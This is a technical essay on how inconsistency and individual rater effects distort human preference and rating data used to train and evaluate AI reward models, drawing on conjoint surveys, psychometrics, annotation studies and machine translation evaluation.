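A conjoint survey is closer to the comparisons that train reward models. It shows respondents two profiles with randomly varied attributes, for example of political candidates or housing developments, and asks which they prefer. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published studies with 3,289 new respondents. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. They picked the same profile 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the studies. Because of the swap, a respondent who always picks the profile on the left looks inconsistent rather than perfectly consistent.

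At 75% self-agreement, the flip rate f is about 0.15. A profile that 80% of people prefer then gets 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.70, or 71% of the votes. Flips also multiply every difference in support by 1 − 2f, so an attribute that raises a candidate's true support by 10 points raises its vote share by only 7. A larger survey would measure the 7 more precisely but would not bring it closer to 10. Clayton and colleagues correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − 2f, and they widen the standard error to allow for uncertainty in f.

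Inconsistency can understate, overstate or reverse a difference between groups. Suppose 70% of crowd workers and 66% of experts prefer X, and their flip rates are 0.20 and 0.05. X will get 62% of the crowd workers' votes and 64% of the experts', so the experts will seem to like X more. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability was often lower among younger, non-white and male respondents. When they corrected 4,422 estimated differences between subgroups, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign. In one study of attitudes to immigrants, the correction reduced a gender difference from 4 points to half a point. An apparent difference in taste between two groups of raters may therefore come from a difference in consistency, and ruling that out requires a separate flip rate for each group.

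Clayton and colleagues also estimated self-agreement without repeated tasks. Because profiles consist of a fixed list of attributes, they could count how many attributes differed between two of a respondent's tasks. They plotted the rate of matching choices against this count and extended the line to zero differences. The result was close to the directly measured self-agreement in all eight studies. Free-form responses from a language model have no such list of attributes, so the method is hard to apply to them.

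### When the assumptions fail

Flip rates differ between items, and pooling the items understates the average flip rate. If items have an average flip rate of f̄, the average self-disagreement rate is

2f̄(1 − f̄) − 2Var(f),

where Var(f) is the variance of the flip rates across items. The formula for f ignores the last term, so it treats a low r as a sign of a low flip rate when part of the reduction comes from the variation.

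Suppose a stratum contains equal numbers of items with uniform, divided and mixed populations of raters. Each item has a 60% vote for X, so sorting by vote share puts them together. Their self-disagreement rates are 0.48, 0 and 0.42, which average 0.30. That average gives a flip rate of 0.18, although the true average flip rate is 0.23. The corrected share is then 66% for every item, when the true shares are 100%, 60% and 75%. Gordon and colleagues found a similar self-disagreement rate, 0.291, in the stratum just below 60%. Their figure may be a fair average, but it can't show which comments truly divide people.

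Clayton and colleagues found little sign of this problem in conjoint surveys. They measured self-agreement on 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples, and the two sets of results correlated at only 0.23, not significantly different from zero. The corresponding correlation across types of respondent was 0.85. But with about 50 respondents per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, sampling error was several percentage points, enough to hide modest differences between pairs. The pairs also came from the same short list of sources and headlines. Preference data for language models range from near-identical responses to pairs in which one response is plainly wrong, so their flip rates probably vary more.

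Other assumptions can fail even on a single item. The table below gives r and the vote share as they would be in a very large sample.

| How raters behave | Raters who prefer X | Vote for X | r | Estimated f | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips 30% of the time | 75% | 60% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 75% |
| The same, but half copy their first answer | 75% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 63% |
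| X's supporters never flip; Y's flip 25% of the time | 60% | 70% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 74% |
| 40% always pick X, 20% always pick Y, 40% pick at random | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 63% |

In the second row, the copied answers lower r, so some of the noise is still counted as disagreement after the correction. A repeated misreading has the same effect. None of the 9,472 respondents in Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing a repeat, but they were comparing tables of random attributes, which are easy to forget. Raters may be more likely to remember a response with a striking joke or an obvious mistake.

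In the third row, the correction increases the error. X's share of the vote was already too high because only Y's supporters flip, and the formula pushes it further from an even split. The correction works only if flip rates are unrelated to which option people prefer, and two answers per rater aren't enough to test this. Estimating a separate flip rate for each side takes at least three answers per rater, and a fourth makes it possible to check the fit.

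In the last row, 40% of raters have no primary choice, but the formula assigns everyone a side and gives 63% for X and 37% for Y. With two answers per rater, this population is indistinguishable from one in which everybody has a preference and answers against it 11% of the time. Four answers per rater would distinguish them, because 15% of people would split their answers two and two in the population with undecided raters, compared with 6% if everyone had a preference.

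### Preferences with strength

The flip model treats a changed answer as a mistake that is equally likely whether the rater strongly or barely prefers X. Random-utility models instead explain changed answers by how close the options are. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that a person's impression of each thing varies from moment to moment, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. If two things make similar impressions on average, the choice will change often. His law applied "fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer", so the randomness represented variation within one rater.

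Thurstone also used the same idea for differences between people, as Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, explains. In 1958 the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock gave each source its own term:

utility of option j to person i = μ_ij + ε_ij.

Here μ_ij is the person's own average evaluation of the option, and ε_ij is the deviation at the moment of choice. Böckenholt points out that the two can't be told apart if each person ranks one set of options once.

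For a single pair, let d be how far a rater leans towards X on average, and suppose d is normally distributed across raters with mean δ and standard deviation σ. Each answer adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. A rater then picks X with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected vote share for X is Φ(δ/√(1 + σ²)), and the share of raters who lean towards X is Φ(δ/σ). If X gets 60% of the vote and 42% of raters change their answers, the fitted values are about 0.28 for δ and 0.50 for σ. About 72% of raters then lean towards X, close to the flip model's 75%.

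The two models give a similar headcount but differ in whether all raters are equally inconsistent. In the flip model, every rater has a flip rate of 0.30. In the random-utility model, a rater with a d of 1 goes against their usual choice 16% of the time and one with a d of 0.1 does so 46% of the time, so a changed answer is evidence of a weak preference.

This affects whether to correct the votes at all. In an appendix, Clayton and colleagues accept that their correction "should be avoided" if respondents follow a random-utility model and make no other errors. In the uniform population, for example, 60% is the right forecast of how often people will pick X, and a corrected share of 100% would exaggerate a slight preference. Clayton and colleagues think respondents in conjoint surveys are unlikely to fit such a model without other errors, partly because people violate expected utility theory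 in experiments. That is weak evidence, since expected utility theory is about choices between gambles and a random-utility model doesn't depend on it. The correction still recovers the majority's primary choice if people choose each option in proportion to how strongly they favour it, which is called probability matching.

Random-utility models extend to many items by giving each rater their own scores. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes a version in which the score of response i for rater s is μ_i + U_si, where μ_i is the average score and U_si is the rater's departure from it. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a mixed model for choices. *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data* (Böckenholt, 2001) says that standard multilevel software can estimate this model. In an older model by Lancaster and Quade, raters' probabilities of choosing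 X follow a beta distribution. With the same 60% vote and 42% of answers changing, that model implies that about 71% of raters lean towards X.

When each rater is modeled with their own scores for the responses, inconsistency can show up without exact repeats. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of fixed scores can explain all three choices. Someone choosing at random would produce such a circle a quarter of the time. But Cattelan notes that circles can also be systematic, when different aspects of the options matter in different comparisons. A rater might choose on accuracy when one response contains an error and on style otherwise. Rankings can't reveal circles, because putting responses in order rules them out. The rankings of four to nine responses that OpenAI collected in 2022 therefore contain many comparisons but can't provide this kind of evidence about consistency.

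### Errors and real changes of preference

Psychologists who study choices between gambles had the flip model long before machine learning did. They call it a true-and-error model, and Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, traces it to work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. In the notation used here, the probabilities for two answers to the same question are

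both X: q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

both Y: qf² + (1 − q)(1 − f)²

X then Y: f(1 − f)

Y then X: f(1 − f).

The model can be tested by analysing all four patterns instead of just the share of changed answers. It predicts that as many people will switch from X to Y as from Y to X. In one of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples, 25 people out of 100 switch in one direction and 5 in the other, which the model can't explain. Something must have changed people's choices between the first answer and the second, such as practice or the intervening questions. Equal numbers don't prove the model right, however. In another of his examples, 50 people choose one option twice, 30 choose the other twice and 10 switch each way. The model fits these counts perfectly with a flip rate of 0.11, but the population with 40% undecided raters would give the same counts.

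The larger difference from the flip model is how Birnbaum uses time. He assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed within a session but may change between sessions. Each question therefore appears twice in a session, with many others in between, and the person may return for more sessions. Changed answers within a session measure error. If answers change more often between sessions, the excess measures real changes in preference.

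Let r_w be the self-disagreement rate within sessions, r_b the rate between sessions and c the probability that the true preference has changed. If it hasn't changed, the answers differ with probability r_w, and if it has, they differ with probability 1 − r_w. So r_b = (1 − c)r_w + c(1 − r_w), and

c = (r_b − r_w) / (1 − 2r_w).

If answers change on 18% of repeats within a session and 26% between sessions, the flip rate is 0.10 and the true preference has changed between sessions in 12.5% of cases. With only the repeats a week apart, the estimated flip rate would have been 0.15. The calculation depends on people not remembering their answers within the session, because memory reduces how often answers change there and makes preferences seem less stable than they are.

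In Birnbaum's earlier experiments with a colleague, some people reversed all twenty of their choices between two blocks of trials, which suggests that real changes do occur. Even someone who tossed a coin for every answer would do that in only about one in a million comparisons of two blocks. These people probably changed their rule for choosing, which would make their answers change together. In preference data, a rater's choices would also change together if the rater stopped rewarding long answers halfway through a project, and a model that assumes independent flips would wrongly count those changes as unrelated errors.

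Repeats also help to show whether circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) are real, since a circle caused by a slip would seldom recur. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) asked 220 participants to judge each problem four times, which let him fit two error rates per problem instead of one. He found violations of transitivity, which rules out such circles, at a rate of about 3%. Studying one person at a time takes far more data. *Individual true and error model* (2020) notes that such experiments often need several sessions of an hour or more, much more than most labelling projects ask of a rater on a handful of items.

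## What do many judgments from one rater reveal about that rater?

Most labelling projects give each rater many different items and never the same one twice. Such data reveal a rater's habits, because a habit affects many items in the same way while slips tend to average out. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), a guide for researchers who work with ratings, covers five effects: severity, central tendency (staying near the middle of the scale), randomness, halo (letting one overall impression influence the scores on separate criteria) and differential severity (being harsher on some kinds of work than on others).

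### Correcting for severity

Suppose two raters score responses from 1 to 7. The lenient one scores half a point above the average rater, and the harsh one half a point below. The lenient rater judges only system A and gives it an average score of 5.2, while the harsh rater judges only system B and gives it an average of 4.6. System A seems better by 0.6. Adjusting for each rater's severity gives 5.2 − 0.5 = 4.7 for A and 4.6 + 0.5 = 5.1 for B, so B is actually better by 0.4.

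To justify this correction, the developer needs to measure the difference in severity on responses that both raters have scored. The two averages alone aren't enough, because they would be the same if the raters were equally strict and A really were 0.6 better. If the lenient rater averages 5.5 and the harsh one 4.5 on the same 30 responses, the quality of the responses can't explain the difference.

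The estimate of that difference has some error, which carries over to the corrected scores. If the interaction and residual variances add to 0.60, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the one-point difference is √(2 × 0.60/30) = 0.20. B's lead of 0.4 is then only two standard errors from zero, before counting error in the systems' averages. With ten shared responses instead of 30, the standard error would be 0.35, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

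An analyst can compare two raters who share no items if other raters link them. If Ana and Ben have scored some of the same responses, and so have Ben and Chloe, the analyst can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben, though the errors of the two links add up. In Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, the complete plan for scoring a set of essays has 1,152 ratings. A reduced plan that still connects every rater has 180, but gives less precise results. When most work gets only one rating, *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having every rater score one common set.

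*Rating, Judges and Fairness* points out that random assignment can replace shared items. If responses are assigned to raters at random, the raters' averages should differ only because of severity and chance. The chance differences are larger than with shared items because each rater judges different responses. In the worked example, 45 random responses per rater would give the same precision as 30 shared ones, but those 45 are part of the ordinary workload. A developer who randomly mixes both systems' responses in every rater's queue may not need to correct for severity at all.

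### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting half a point treats severity as equally important everywhere on the scale. In practice a harsh rater has less room to differ on a response that nearly everyone scores at the top. The many-facet Rasch model allows for this by working with the odds of moving from one score to the next. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, extended a model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch had devised for tests. With symbols adapted to AI outputs, it is

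ln(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_c − ρ_r − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that rater r gives response n a score of k on criterion c, and P_k−1 is the probability of the score just below. The quality of the response is θ_n. The difficulty of the criterion is δ_c, which is higher when responses seldom score well on it. The rater's severity is ρ_r, which is positive for harsh raters, and the threshold τ_k measures how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds, so one extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by e, or about 2.7.

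On a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, one extra logit of rater severity lowers the expected score of a middling response from 3.9 to 3.0. It lowers the expected score of an excellent response only from 4.8 to 4.5.

The model can also describe raters who stay near the middle of the scale, if each rater has their own thresholds. Suppose a good response is two logits above the centre of the scale after allowing for severity. A rater with the thresholds given earlier gives it a 5 about 57% of the time. A rater with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 gives it a 5 about 21% of the time and usually gives it a 4. The second rater is as reluctant to give a poor response a 1 as to give a good response a 5, so the two raters can have the same average score and the same severity.

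Linacre and colleagues tried the model on a certification exam for technicians who prepare tissue samples. Fifteen judges scored 287 candidates on 15 tasks, from 0 to 3. Three judges divided each candidate's tasks among themselves, with one judge per task, and the rotating combinations linked all the judges. The judges' severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, with standard errors of about 0.09. Two candidates who scored 25 and 33 points out of 45 had nearly equal ability estimates, 0.43 and 0.41 logits, because the first had harsh judges and the second had lenient ones.

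That pair is an extreme case. The three harshest judges had an average severity of 0.36 logits and the three most lenient −0.34, so few candidates could have been so lucky or unlucky. The estimates also depend on the version of the model. When Linacre and colleagues gave each judge their own thresholds, the harshest judge's severity rose from 0.51 to 0.90.

### Raters of AI summaries

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the version with individual thresholds to data from an early OpenAI project on summarization. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 model variants, from human writers and from copying each article's first three sentences. At least two raters had scored 371 of the summaries, and their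 agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 depending on the criterion, on a weighted kappa scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most raters had severity estimates near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. One of the harsh raters, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish plot these estimates but don't list their values. Most raters' scores bunched at 7, but the three harsh raters' scores didn't, so part of what the model counts as severity may be a willingness to use the whole scale.

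T5, a large supervised model, had the highest raw average of any model, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models' relative standing. However, some of the change had nothing to do with raters, since a Rasch-type model without rater terms had already moved the larger of the two feedback-trained models from third place to second.

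The corrected ranking is weak evidence for two further reasons. First, according to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Second, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system because a single model of all the systems could not be estimated. A Rasch model has no natural zero, so each fit has its own zero point. Scores from different fits are comparable only if the fits share a reference, such as a constant severity for each rater, but here the severities varied from system to system. The two researchers describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

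### A taste for longer answers

A rater who likes long answers is lenient with them and harsh with short ones, which is a case of differential severity. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) gives the example of raters who respond differently to male and female examinees. Analysts can test for this by including in their model an interaction between the rater and a feature of the work.

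Suppose a rater scores 30 long and 30 short responses that a large panel has also scored. The rater averages 0.4 above the panel on the long ones and 0.4 below it on the short ones, so their overall severity is zero. The difference between the two averages is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.20 if the variance is 0.60 as before. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the rater probably favours long responses, although they have never judged anything twice.

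The comparison with the panel is necessary because long responses may actually be better. It removes the effect of any quality that all raters recognize, but also of any taste they all share, so it shows only how this rater differs from the others. The analyst also has to think of testing for length. Testing many features produces false positives, and checking 100 raters for 20 leanings each at the usual 5% significance level would turn up about 100 leanings that don't exist.

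### Error rates and the one true answer

When raters sort items into categories, a single severity number is often too crude, because a rater may confuse some categories more than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their model assumes that every item has one true category. Let p_k be the share of items whose true category is k, and let π_rkl be the probability that rater r answers l when the truth is k. The probability of all the answers to item i is then

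Σ_k p_k Π_r Π_l (π_rkl)^(n_irl),

where n_irl is the number of times rater r gave that item the answer l.

The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the true categories, usually based on the votes. It counts each rater's errors against that guess, then updates the guess by giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. Suppose two categories, X and Y, are equally common. One rater who is right 90% of the time chooses X, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose Y. The odds in favour of X are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so the model gives X a probability of 80% even though most of the raters chose Y.

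Dawid and Skene's model allowed repeated ratings from the start, since the count n_irl can exceed 1, and their data included some. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes how five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them went through the records three times, several weeks apart. Neither paper models the effect of time. Given a patient's true category, the model treats an anaesthetist's second rating as independent of the first, just like a rating from another anaesthetist.

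The anaesthetist who rated everyone three times gave patient 12 a 2 each time, while the four others gave 3, 3, 4 and 3. Pullin and colleagues' fitted model makes 2 the most probable category, so one person's three answers outweighed those of four colleagues, although this patient's classification is among the five least certain. If that anaesthetist simply had a settled view of the patient, the second and third answers added little evidence about the patient's health, and counting all three as one would probably have reversed the result.

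*BayesPath* (2026), which adapts the model to an AI system that reads pathology slides, instead counts the system's repeated votes on a slide as one observation. This would be right if repeats added no information, whereas Dawid and Skene's version would be right if repeats were fully independent. Human repeats probably fall somewhere in between.

Assuming one true answer makes sense for tooth decay. In another dataset that Pullin and colleagues analyse, five dentists examined X-rays, and only the fifth saw decay in 789 of the teeth. The model estimates that this dentist is good at recognizing decayed teeth and poor at recognizing healthy ones. The same reasoning can mislead when applied to preferences. In the divided population of the tablecloth example, the model has to treat one of the two groups as error-prone.

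Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) relax the assumption in *NUTMEG* by allowing each group of raters its own true answer. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid and Skene's model became worse at recovering the minority's answers, while the new model recovered most of them. But the analyst has to supply the groups, and the new model counts any departure from a rater's group as "spam", whatever its cause. The simulated raters had no personal tastes, so the test can't show how the model would treat a rater who sincerely disagrees with their own group.

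### Ratings and choices

A rater's severity doesn't affect which of two responses they choose, because taking half a point off both leaves the difference between them unchanged. A rater who stays near the middle of the scale may often answer "tie" or "slightly better", but this habit rarely changes which response wins. A preference for length still affects the choice, since the rater in the example above would give a long response an extra 0.8 points over a short one. Choices also carry less information than scores, because two bad responses and two good ones can give the same result.

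This suggests that raters should agree more on choices than on ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this with 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with a different group of five experts for each category. The experts scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. They also compared 612 pairs of paintings per category on the same aspects. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's choices and ratings into separate rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. These values correspond to average rank correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62.

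Severity can't explain the gap, because a constant shift in an expert's scores leaves that expert's ranking unchanged. Two other differences between ratings and choices might explain it. Ratings from 1 to 5 leave many of the 50 paintings in a category tied. Each painting also got only one rating per aspect from each expert but took part in about 24 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of choices remained when they equalized the number of judgments. They still use ratings to set the scale, using paintings with close agreement among the experts' scores as fixed points.

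*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found no such advantage for the kind of data used to train reward models. Its 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Two raters judged each pair, and every rater used both formats at different times. The weighted kappa between raters was 0.38 for ratings converted into preferences and 0.40 for direct choices. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have mattered more than the format. The study also compared single judgments, whereas the painting study ranked items from many choices.

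An individual rater's ratings and choices gave the same result (A, B or no preference) on only 60% of pairs, and opposite winners on 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and choices may measure different things. But each rater used each format only once per pair, so ordinary inconsistency could account for many of the mismatches. A second round of choices would have shown how often raters matched their own earlier choices. If they did so only 65% of the time, changing the format would have made little difference.

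Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that raters mostly disagreed on different pairs in the two formats, with a correlation of 0.2 between the sizes of the disagreements. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. But with two raters per pair, each disagreement is a very noisy measure of ambiguity, so the correlation would be low even if the same pairs were ambiguous in both formats.

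### Quirks about single items

With only one rating per item, an analyst can't tell a rater's lasting dislike of a particular joke from a slip, even after allowing for severity, thresholds and a taste for length. The analyst can still set a minimum for stable taste. If every rater leaned for or against length by 0.4 points, and half the responses were long, these leanings would account for 0.4² = 0.16 of the combined 0.60 in the worked example. Stable taste would then be at least 0.16, and the other 0.44 could be taste or noise. Finding more leanings would raise the minimum but could never show that the remainder was noise.

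This makes it risky to judge raters by how well they fit a model. In Linacre and colleagues' exam, the scores of the four most lenient judges varied 22% to 33% more than the model predicted. Those judges may have been careless, or they may have held steady but unusual opinions of particular candidates. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters with extreme severity or centrality for retraining. A project that also flagged raters for poor fit would flag consistent raters with uncommon tastes along with careless ones, unless it first asked them to score some of the same responses again.

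## How often do people repeat their own judgments?

When people answer the same two-option question twice, their answers match about 68% to 81% of the time in the studies described here. Under the simple flip model, that means a flip rate between 0.11 and 0.20. The figures are hard to compare because the studies varied in the kinds of items repeated, the time between repeats and what counted as the same answer.

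### Preferences between AI responses

The closest match to reward-model training data is the small set of repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of AI assistants that remember facts about their users. Participants supplied recent queries and personal details from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each query, a model wrote one response with access to some of those details and one without. Participants rated which response they would rather receive on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

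Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Under the flip model, this agreement rate implies a flip rate of 0.20.

That estimate is very imprecise. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for self-agreement would be about 57% to 79%. But each person contributed seven or eight of them on average, and some people are probably more consistent than others. If repeats by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 54% to 82%, which corresponds to a flip rate between 0.10 and 0.35.

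Ties add to the uncertainty. Participants had picked a side the first time in all 75 comparisons, so anyone who answered "about the same" on the repeat counts as having changed. Ties made up 148 of the 821 judgments in the full dataset. If 8 of the 24 changed answers were ties, leaving them out would lower the flip rate to 0.14.

Participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. Random-utility models predict a difference in this direction, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers still cited the low repeat rate for slight preferences as their reason for testing reward models only on strong preferences.

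These pairs may have been easier to judge consistently than most. An AI model screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which the personal details made the most difference. Participants would probably change their answers more often if the two responses were nearly identical. Only one participant judged each pair, so there is no inter-rater agreement rate to compare with the 68%.

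In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters repeated their own similarity scores. Eight raters scored how similar two AI responses to the same prompt were, from 1 to 5. They scored overall similarity first, then meaning and form separately in a later round. For each of these three scores, there were 24 repeats in which a rater saw an earlier pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Raters gave the same score in 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No score changed by more than one point.

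Different raters' scores for overall similarity differed by more than one point in about 22% of comparisons. None of the 24 repeated scores differed that much from the same rater's first score, so the corresponding rate for a single rater is probably below 12%. The raters therefore seem to have had lasting disagreements about what makes two responses similar, although 24 repeats cover few pairs. Similarity may also be easier to judge consistently than quality.

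### Four labelling tasks, two weeks apart

*Consistency is Key* found 56 natural language processing papers that report self-agreement. Fifteen of them don't give enough information to work out how long raters waited between judgments. In most of the others, raters judged the repeated items within a single session. The longer gaps ranged from a few minutes to a year.

For their own experiment, the researchers recruited 30 crowd workers in the United States, all native English speakers with a perfect approval record on the recruitment platform. The workers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, and the researchers invited them back two weeks later to repeat the labelling. One task was to decide whether a text was offensive, and another was to label it positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task, raters said whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.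 In the anaphora task, they said whether an expression referred to something, as "it" does in "it broke" but not in "it rained".

Sixteen workers completed both rounds of all four tasks. They gave the same label as before 74.2% of the time, while two different raters agreed 66.7% of the time.

| Task | Labels | Inter-rater agreement | Self-agreement | Ratio of disagreement rates (self ÷ inter-rater) |
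|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

For offensive language, raters changed their own label on 25.6% of repeats, and two raters gave different labels on 31.7% of comparisons, a ratio of 81%. In the tablecloth example, the ratio would be 100% for the uniform population, 0% for the divided one and 88% for the mixed one, so these tasks are closest to the mixed population. About three quarters of the disagreement between raters came from inconsistency, and the rest from lasting differences between people.

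Lasting differences between raters had the largest share in entailment, and the tasks on offensive language and anaphora had the highest agreement of both kinds. These results don't support the researchers' expectation that offensiveness and sentiment would be more subjective than entailment and anaphora, which many people in the field regard as objective.

Raters would probably repeat more than 74.2% of their labels on a random sample of texts, because the researchers deliberately chose texts on which earlier raters had often disagreed. The dropouts may have raised the figure, if the 14 workers who didn't finish were less careful than the 16 who did. If those 14 had finished and repeated 60% of their labels, the average for all 30 would have been 68%. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers, on the same platform and with a similar gap between ratings, found self-agreement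 of 74.5%.

The inconsistency depended more on the text than on the rater. Individual raters' self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. After allowing for chance, self-agreement had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across raters and about 12 across texts. Removing the least consistent of these raters would therefore have improved the labels very little, though the strict recruitment may already have kept out careless workers.

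The researchers also used the results to test the two-by-two guide described earlier. Under its rules, 40.0% of the texts were straightforward, 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult, and 14.5% drew differing perspectives. The remaining 9.0% fell in the cell that should be nearly empty, where raters agree with one another but not with themselves.

The labels that two researchers gave the texts after reading them didn't explain the agreement rates. Before they discussed their differences, the two researchers' agreement with each other was barely above chance for anaphora and sentiment (kappa values of 0.02 and 0.11) and only 0.47 for entailment.

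The guide could still be right, because this was a weak test. Each text had only 16 repeats, so if a text's true self-agreement were 75%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That range is wide enough to put many texts in the wrong cell. The readers' labels were also unreliable. For now, the guide is a reasonable way to describe a whole dataset, but this is too little data for using it to sort single items.

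### Seventy-five years of survey answers

Survey researchers have studied this inconsistency for much longer. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) measured it in 53 online surveys over three years. Most used the conjoint format described earlier and repeated a question after several others in the same survey. On average, 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, which gives a flip rate of 0.13.

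Jenke and King point out that this percentage measures inconsistency only if nothing relevant changes between the two questions, respondents don't remember the first one, and people who drop out are as consistent as those who stay. A longer gap makes respondents less likely to remember the first question, but it makes the other two conditions harder to meet. They asked both questions in one survey, which avoided most dropouts and left little time for anything to change.

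Jenke and King also reanalysed a 1948 study in which voters in Elmira, New York, reported their vote choice twice, a month apart. They calculated a range to allow for dropouts and found that between 11% and 33% of voters had changed their answer. They call the old and new estimates indistinguishable, which is true, but a range this wide would be compatible with almost any of their modern surveys.

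Improving the questions made little difference to how consistently people answered them. In four randomized experiments, Jenke and King compared questions from a national election survey with versions that the survey's designers had rewritten to fix known flaws. Respondents were slightly more consistent on two of the new versions and slightly less consistent on the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

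Time mattered much more. In the conjoint surveys, respondents who spent about two seconds on a question changed their answer roughly half the time, as often as if they had answered at random. The rate levelled off at about 22% for people who spent ten seconds or more. Careless people may also be fast, so Jenke and King then assigned time limits at random. Half of the respondents with a two-second limit changed their answer, compared with 26% of those with six seconds. A labelling project could likewise check whether the answers that change are mostly those given fastest. The ten-second threshold won't carry over, since AI responses can take minutes to read.

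### Repeats in machine translation evaluation

Repeated judgments have long been a normal part of machine translation evaluation. In the field's annual competition, raters used to rank five translations of a sentence on one screen, which gave ten pairwise comparisons. The organizers chose the sentences so that some comparisons reappeared on later screens. They could then calculate self-agreement from the raters' ordinary work, and raters had little reason to notice a repeat.

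In the 2013 competition, kappa was at most 0.40 between different raters and at most 0.65 between repeated judgments by the same rater. If "better", "worse" and "equal" were equally common, raters would agree a third of the time by chance, and these kappas would correspond to agreement rates of 60% and 77%.

Newer methods ask raters to mark the errors in a translation. For *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the same raters annotated the same documents again after two months. The researchers compared the scores for each segment and checked whether raters had marked the same or overlapping passages both times. They had to decide how much overlap counts as the same answer, which isn't necessary when raters choose between two responses.

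### What counts as the same answer

Raters have more chances to change their answer when a scale offers more options. In *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), crowd workers used a nine-point scale to rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were. The study presented 180 of the terms twice, and workers changed their rating on 37% of the repeats. When a rating changed, it moved by 1.27 points on average.

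Relative to the length of the scale, these raters were about as consistent as those in Qiu and colleagues' study. They changed a larger share of their scores, 37% compared with 21% to 33% on Qiu and colleagues' five-point scale. But their average change over all repeats, counting unchanged scores as zero, was 0.37 × 1.27 = 0.47 points, or about 6% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. In Qiu and colleagues' study, it was 5% to 8%.

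The same issue complicates one of Jenke and King's results. Across 11 survey questions, they found that people changed their answers more often when a question took longer to answer. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation. Jenke and King attribute this to complexity, which for them includes the number of possible answers. The regulation question had a seven-point scale, so someone who moved from 4 to 5 counts as having changed their answer. The 53% therefore can't be compared with the 23% for two-option questions.

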